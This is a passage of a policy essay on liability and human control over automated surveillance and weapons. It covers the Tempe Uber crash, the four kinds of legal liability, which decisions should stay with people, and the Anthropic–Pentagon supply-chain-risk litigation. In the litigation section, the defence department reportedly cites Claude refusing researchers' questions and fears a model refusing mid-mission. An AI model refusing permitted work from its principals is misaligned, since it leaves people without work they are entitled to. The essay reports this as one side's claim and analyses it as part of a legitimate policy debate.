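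Who gets blamed also depends on which record comes out first. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Video of the safety driver looking down appeared within days, and the local police chief suggested Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later a preliminary federal report described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's automatic braking had been switched off. A coastguard that publishes its operator's log should also publish the software's log and settings at the same time.

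The pattern does not always hold. Elish contrasts these accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Blame fell on the manufacturer, partly because inquiries had been under way for months before the public heard about the overdoses. Her cases illustrate how blame can be misplaced but cannot show how often this happens, and she deals more with public perception than with legal liability. The Air France pilots, moreover, did make serious mistakes.

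### Four kinds of liability

The law divides the question of who answers into several questions, with different defendants and different standards of proof.

| Kind | Who answers | What someone usually has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | An individual, or in some countries a company | A forbidden act with a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness |
| Command responsibility | A commander or other superior | Subordinates committed crimes, and the superior knew or should have known and failed to prevent or punish them |
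| State responsibility | A state | Its forces or officials broke an international obligation |
| Civil liability | A person, company or public body | Negligence or a defective product caused damage |

Suppose a navy's armed drone sinks the fishing boat instead. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an operator who honestly mistook the boat for a hostile vessel has probably not committed one. Command responsibility may not apply either, because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and software can't commit a crime. The law comes closest to Sparrow's gap here. But a commander who released the drone knowing it could not tell fishing boats from hostile vessels might be personally guilty of an indiscriminate attack.

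State responsibility covers much of what remains, because a state answers for what its armed forces do, usually without proof that anyone had a guilty mind. The ICRC holds that individuals and the parties to a conflict remain responsible for a weapon's effects, whatever system they use, but acknowledges that decision-support software can make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce. The weakness of state responsibility is that the fisherman's family will rarely find a court that can hear their claim against a foreign state.

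The Tempe crash shows that criminal and civil liability can fall on different parties. Uber settled with the victim's family within two weeks. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In the coastguard's collision, a criminal case against the operator would probably fail, because someone who had four seconds and a misleading label was hardly reckless. A gap in the log would also help the operator, because a prosecutor must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt. The fisherman has a better chance in a civil court. He could argue that the coastguard was negligent in giving one operator so many alerts, or that the supplier's speed calculation was defective.

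In a civil claim, however, missing records usually hurt the person with the burden of proof, here the fisherman. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, partly corrects this. A court can presume that a product was defective if the supplier withholds relevant evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. But a drone that only looks for boats is probably not a high-risk system under the AI Act, so its supplier may have no duty to log anything. If the drone never stored its navigation data, the supplier has none to disclose, and the fisherman may be unable to prove that the software got the speed wrong.

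## Which decisions must stay with a person

Many states and campaigners want a person to make some decisions before any action is taken, however accurate the software is and however much it records, because a court can compensate a fisherman for an injury but cannot reverse his death. They disagree about which decisions these are. The nine candidates below are ordered roughly by how much each directly affects someone.

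| Decision | A possible mistake | Can anyone put it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding data | Software deletes the only picture of a sinking boat | Only if a copy exists |
| Retasking a sensor | The camera turns away from the boat | Usually, by looking again |
| Tracking a person | Software records an innocent person's movements | In part: staff can delete the record but cannot unlearn it |
| Confirming identity | An officer accepts a false match | Yes, if someone notices before anyone acts |
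| Adding someone to a watchlist | Every camera looks for the wrong person | Yes, once somebody finds the error |
| Stopping or arresting | Police detain the wrong person | In part, through release and compensation |
| Selecting a target | A commander or a program marks a civilian for attack | Yes, until the attack |
| Using force | A civilian dies | No |
| Nuclear launch | A false alarm starts a nuclear war | No |

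The order is only a guide. Discarding a picture of a sinking boat does nothing directly to anyone, but the people on the boat may drown because of it.

### Reasons to reserve a decision for a person

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on extrajudicial killings, warned that a machine might violate human dignity if it killed people without a human first deliberating about it, as Brehm recounts in *Defending the Boundary* (2017). Asaro similarly compares the decision to kill with a trial, in which a person must weigh the case before the state may punish anyone. On this view, a killing can be wrong even if the machine chose the same person a careful soldier would have chosen, because nobody considered whether that person should die. The argument supports reserving for humans the decisions to launch nuclear weapons, use force against people and select people as targets. It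 has little bearing on turning a camera or shooting down a missile, which has nobody aboard.

Artillery crews also kill people whom nobody has considered one by one, and few people think that artillery violates dignity in this special way. A harder objection is that if human crews would kill ten civilians in a village and a machine would kill five, the villagers would probably choose the machine. It is not known whether machines would kill fewer people. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Russia's delegate claims that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* counters that civilians have fared no better in the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts. Neither source gives figures that isolate the effect of autonomy.

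Under the dignity argument, the person who approves a target must also deliberate in the way Heyns and Asaro describe. If the account of Lavender's 20-second reviews is accurate, a person approved each target without that deliberation.

Brehm's answer depends on which law applies. The law of war allows soldiers to attack people because they belong to a category, such as enemy combatants. Human rights law, which governs policing, generally requires a reason specific to the individual. She therefore sees some scope for using autonomous weapons lawfully in battle, and extremely little outside it. Outside hostilities, she wants a person actively engaged in every use of force. During hostilities, she wants people to control each attack continuously or at frequent intervals, and to limit its area and duration so that they can notice changes.

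Brehm also reserves for humans the decision about which rules govern the use of force at a given moment. Suppose an army puts an automatic gun on a border fence during a battle, and a month later the people approaching the fence are migrants. The gun and its software are the same, but the law now requires a reason to shoot each particular person, and somebody has to notice that the rules have changed.

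A second reason for keeping people involved is that many legal judgements depend on context. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor, observed that soldiers already struggle to tell whom they may lawfully attack, and that the task requires judgement in circumstances that may change quickly and are hard to categorise. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) gives examples of tasks that are difficult for software, such as recognising an attempt to surrender or telling a walking cane from a gun. Police officers make comparable judgements when they decide whether someone's behaviour justifies an arrest or whether an offence is serious enough to put a suspect on a watchlist, and these decisions require much more context than comparing two photographs.

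People make these judgements badly too, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. An argument based on what software cannot do also fails once software can do it. Developers may well train software to tell canes from guns, since they can collect pictures of both and label them correctly. They are less likely to train it to judge whether destroying a bridge is worth the lives of three civilians, because reasonable commanders disagree about such cases and there is no agreed set of correct answers to train on. The context argument is therefore strongest for decisions that weigh one value against another, and it will probably weaken for recognition tasks.

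The demand that someone be answerable applies to far more of the decisions on the list, because a family may want an explanation for a discarded picture as much as for an arrest. But a person can answer for a threshold chosen months earlier, so this demand alone does not require anyone to be present when the system applies the threshold. Brehm's version is stricter, because she wants people involved closely enough to explain the reasoning behind an algorithm's decision in the particular case. A police force that could tell a man only that his face had scored 0.71 would not meet her requirement, even if a named superintendent had approved the threshold.

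Killing and deleting data are both irreversible, which is a reason for caution about each. But irreversibility is an imperfect argument for requiring human approval, because failing to act can be just as irreversible. For example, a missile could hit a ship's crew while they wait for approval to act.

Launching nuclear weapons in error is usually worse than waiting too long, because a country with missile submarines can still retaliate hours after an attack. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm, partly because he knew that a real first strike would have involved far more than five, which the warning system did not take into account. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's job was to report an attack, not to launch a response, and his superiors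 might have had the same doubts, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war.

The main argument for automating nuclear retaliation is that an enemy might kill a country's leaders before they could order it. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation, but by most accounts the system left the launch to officers in a bunker. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

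### Reasons to delegate one

Speed is a good reason to let a weapon fire at a missile that is seconds away without a person approving the shot. It is also a good reason to let software re-point a camera or keep following a boat. Brehm lists other reasons commentators give for autonomous weapons: they can work without a radio link, stay in position longer, process more data and expose fewer soldiers to harm.

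She also cites critics who think that automation makes the problems of speed and data worse. If one navy automates to gain ten seconds and its rival does the same, both lose human review without gaining any time. The critics add that an army can protect its own soldiers without letting weapons choose targets, as armies already do with remotely piloted drones.

On some narrow tasks, software makes fewer errors than people. Participants in Hua's face-matching experiment would have done better, on average, by copying the system's answers. This is a reason to delegate the first search for boats, clouds or matching faces to software. But a low average error rate in one place is weak evidence that the rate will be low in another. Privacy International points out that software can become unpredictable in surroundings it wasn't designed for, and that an enemy can trick it into mislabelling a person.

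Software is also more consistent, applying the same rule at the beginning and end of a night shift and to everyone who walks past, without personal dislike. But it repeats its mistakes. Suppose an operator misses 20 per cent of boats at random, while software misses only the 5 per cent that leave no wake. If the drone flies past a boat three times, the operator has a 0.8 per cent chance of missing it every time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The software still misses 5 per cent of boats after three passes. Real operators' misses are not fully random, which narrows the gap. The calculation is still a reason to have people check a sample of what the software discards, even when the software is more accurate on a single pass.

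Keeping people from seeing data can also protect those who appear in it. An officer watching raw video can follow a neighbour or save a picture of a stranger, whereas a camera that deletes unmatched faces at once shows officers almost nobody. If people had to approve each deletion in London, they would have to look at three million faces a year. Requiring a human decision to discard data or to make the first comparison of faces would therefore weaken this protection.

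This argument addresses only one kind of privacy harm, a person looking at a picture. Software can also record where people go, and rank them, without anyone watching, so an organisation can afford to scan everyone. Privacy International doubts that existing privacy-preserving technology has solved the problem for weapons that rely on personal data. For a street camera, deleting data on the device does solve part of the problem, as long as nobody changes the setting.

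Dividing the task of confirming identity between software and a person deals with most of the arguments on both sides. Software can do the comparison, which it does well and without showing officers every face. A person can then check the result before anyone acts on it, while any mistake is still easy to correct. The Metropolitan Police's 2,000 alerts a year amount to fewer than six a day, so checking each one carefully would take very little time. Tracking is harder to divide this way because much of the harm comes from the record itself, which exists before anyone reviews it.

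### Where states and campaigners draw the line

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict all others by type of target and by the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The word "directly" means that the ICRC's position still allows a weapon that selects tanks, although a tank usually has a crew, and the weapon could kill those soldiers without anyone having considered whether they in particular should die. The position therefore fits the argument from context better than the argument from dignity, because software can recognise a tank as a military object much more reliably than it can recognise a fighter among civilians.

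Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), also asked for a ban on systems that target people, but was willing to leave that ban to later negotiations so that states could agree on the rest. Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), considers such a ban essential. The coalition also worries that diplomats have focused on legal compliance and risk downplaying meaningful human control. An autonomous weapon might comply with the law without such control, for example by hitting only lawful targets for a year without anyone understanding why it chose them.

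Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but it sees no convincing argument for new restrictions and would let each state choose the form of control. American policy does not reserve any particular step for a person. At the November 2026 review conference, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding rules that around 100 countries supported, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report.

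A serious practical argument against binding rules is that a ban would be hard to verify. Two drones can look identical and differ only in their software, so a state that obeyed the ban could not be sure that its rivals did. The ICRC points to blinding laser weapons, which states prohibited before anyone used them widely. This precedent shows that early bans are possible, but armed forces had much less to gain from blinding lasers than they expect from autonomy.

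Privacy International argues that the debate concentrates too much on war. It says that military technology tends to spread to policing and border control, as drones have, and that data protection law often exempts national security. People at a border may then be protected by neither the rules for weapons nor the rules for civilian data. The group wants states to control the entire life of a system, including the data that goes into it, and to stop armies from reusing civilian data for targeting without clear legal safeguards. It also argues that one operator cannot be the safeguard, because an operator may have too little time to understand a complex system and may trust it too much.

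Privacy International goes too far when it describes personal data as the core of autonomous weapons, which hardly fits a naval gun that shoots down missiles. But its criticism of the debate's scope seems right. A treaty on weapons would not cover most of the decisions in the table, including those about the watchlist, and an unarmed camera can lead to a wrongful arrest.

Legal limits on which decisions a machine may make can also change. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), a designer of defence surveillance systems said that national law, more than any technical limit, currently keeps lethal decisions with humans. He expected that law to change rapidly in an active conflict. He was one of 18 interviewees and the only one from his field, so this is an informed guess about one country.

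### Anthropic and the US defence department

A company can also try to set limits through its contracts. The US defence department began using Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, under a contract signed in July 2025. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Claude normally runs in data centres, not on drones or cameras, but the dispute concerns the same decisions.

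Negotiations failed in February 2026, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination on 3 March. AFP's *Anthropic takes Trump administration to court over Pentagon row* (2026) explains that this label usually applies to companies from adversary countries. The designation stops the department from using Claude and requires its contractors to certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in their work for the department.

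Anthropic sued the Trump administration on 9 March. Its lawyers argued, in a passage quoted in WXXI News' *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026), that helping the department "surveil U.S. persons at scale" and field weapons that may kill without human oversight would contradict the company's founding purpose. They also argued that Anthropic had never developed Claude for such uses and that the government was punishing it for its opinions on AI safety.

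Defence officials denied that the dispute was about lethal weapons or mass surveillance. They said that all their uses would be lawful and that a private company cannot dictate how the government fights. In court, the department cited a risk to operations. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission.

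Anthropic and the department describe the restrictions differently. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits would be much wider than the two exceptions Anthropic has defended in public. If Michael is right, the terms would exclude a lot of software that leaves every decision to a person.

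The courts have split because the department used two different procurement laws. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as invalid under the statute and as unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority still found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The dissenting judge would have required evidence of malice.

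On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies will hesitate to set safeguards if the department can blacklist them for it. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The second designation remains in force.

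Both courts ruled on whether the government may exclude a company that insists on keeping certain military decisions with a person. They did not have to decide which decisions those should be. Both sides have a reasonable case on who should set the limits. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in Rolling Stone's *Was die Anthropic-Klage für die Zukunft von KI im Krieg bedeutet*, asks whether an army should ever sign a contract in which a private company imposes rules stricter than the law. Unlike a supplier, an elected government answers to voters, and a commander needs to know before a mission starts whether the software will perform its task.

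However, a supplier often knows better than its customer where its software fails. The law also sets a low standard, because under American policy a promise to use Claude lawfully would not by itself rule out a fully autonomous weapon. A supplier that doubts its model is reliable enough for such a weapon has good reason to refuse that use, and the department can buy from someone else. OpenAI, a rival developer, signed its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's refusal. It later said it would amend the contract to exclude domestic surveillance of Americans, and a manager in its robotics division resigned over the deal.

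Anthropic's requirement for human oversight applies late in the sensor chain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the American military used Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran, though NPR could not confirm this. If the report is correct, Anthropic accepted that software could help select targets and objected only to removing human oversight. As worded in the lawsuit, its other restriction protects "U.S. persons", so people elsewhere would have to rely on other rules.

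### When a person approves every step

In the lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers used the phrase "without human oversight" for weapons but not for surveillance. Having an operator actually decide on each attack might resolve the objection to an autonomous weapon, but it is less clear that having an operator approve each step would resolve the objection to watching a whole population.

Suppose, for illustration, that it takes ten officers to follow one person around the clock. A force with 1,000 officers available can follow 100 people, so it has to choose them carefully. If cameras track people instead and officers only approve each step the software proposes, at one minute per step, the same 1,000 officers can approve 480,000 steps in an eight-hour day. A person still approves every step, but the shortage of officers no longer protects most of the population from being followed.

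A large surveillance operation used to need many willing people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people, and any of those staff could in principle have refused an order or told someone about it. An officer who sees one alert at a time may not know enough about the whole operation to object to it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes Anthropic's demand for a human in the chain of lethal decisions as only a partial answer to the danger to democracy.

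Reviewers also assess very few of the people the cameras scan. In London they judged about one face in 1,500, and even perfect review would have changed nothing for the other 1,499. Privacy International argues that mass surveillance threatens freedom of assembly, expression and movement. Someone who stays away from a demonstration because of the cameras has lost some of that freedom, even though no officer has made a decision about them and there is no error to correct.

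Defenders of street cameras can reply that this person has misunderstood the system. They can argue that an ordinary demonstrator has little to fear if the list contains only people wanted for serious crimes and the software deletes every other face at once, and that the police should explain this better. This reply is fair when the list is short and the camera stays for one afternoon.

Approving each addition separately becomes a weaker safeguard as the system grows, even if every decision is careful. Suppose a watchlist has 50,000 names and an officer is considering one more. Adding the name might help to catch a burglar and makes almost no difference to anyone else, so the officer reasonably approves it. The same reasoning supported each previous addition and will support the next 50,000. A planner who adds a camera, or an official who extends the storage period by a week, can reason in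 the same way. Each approval may be sensible, but the city can still end up with a system that its residents would have rejected if asked about it as a whole.

Mass surveillance can therefore be wrong even when a person has approved every step, because the officers who approve the steps never decide how much surveillance there should be in total. The EU's requirement that a judge or independent authority approve each real-time use helps with individual operations, but a judge who sees one application at a time may not consider the total either. Privacy International wants states to justify the data processing itself, with independent oversight and without using national security as a blanket excuse. In practice, a legislature would have to decide whether the system should exist and set limits on its scale, such as the number of cameras, the length of the watchlist and how long the police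 may keep data. A police force that wanted to exceed those limits would have to ask the legislature publicly.
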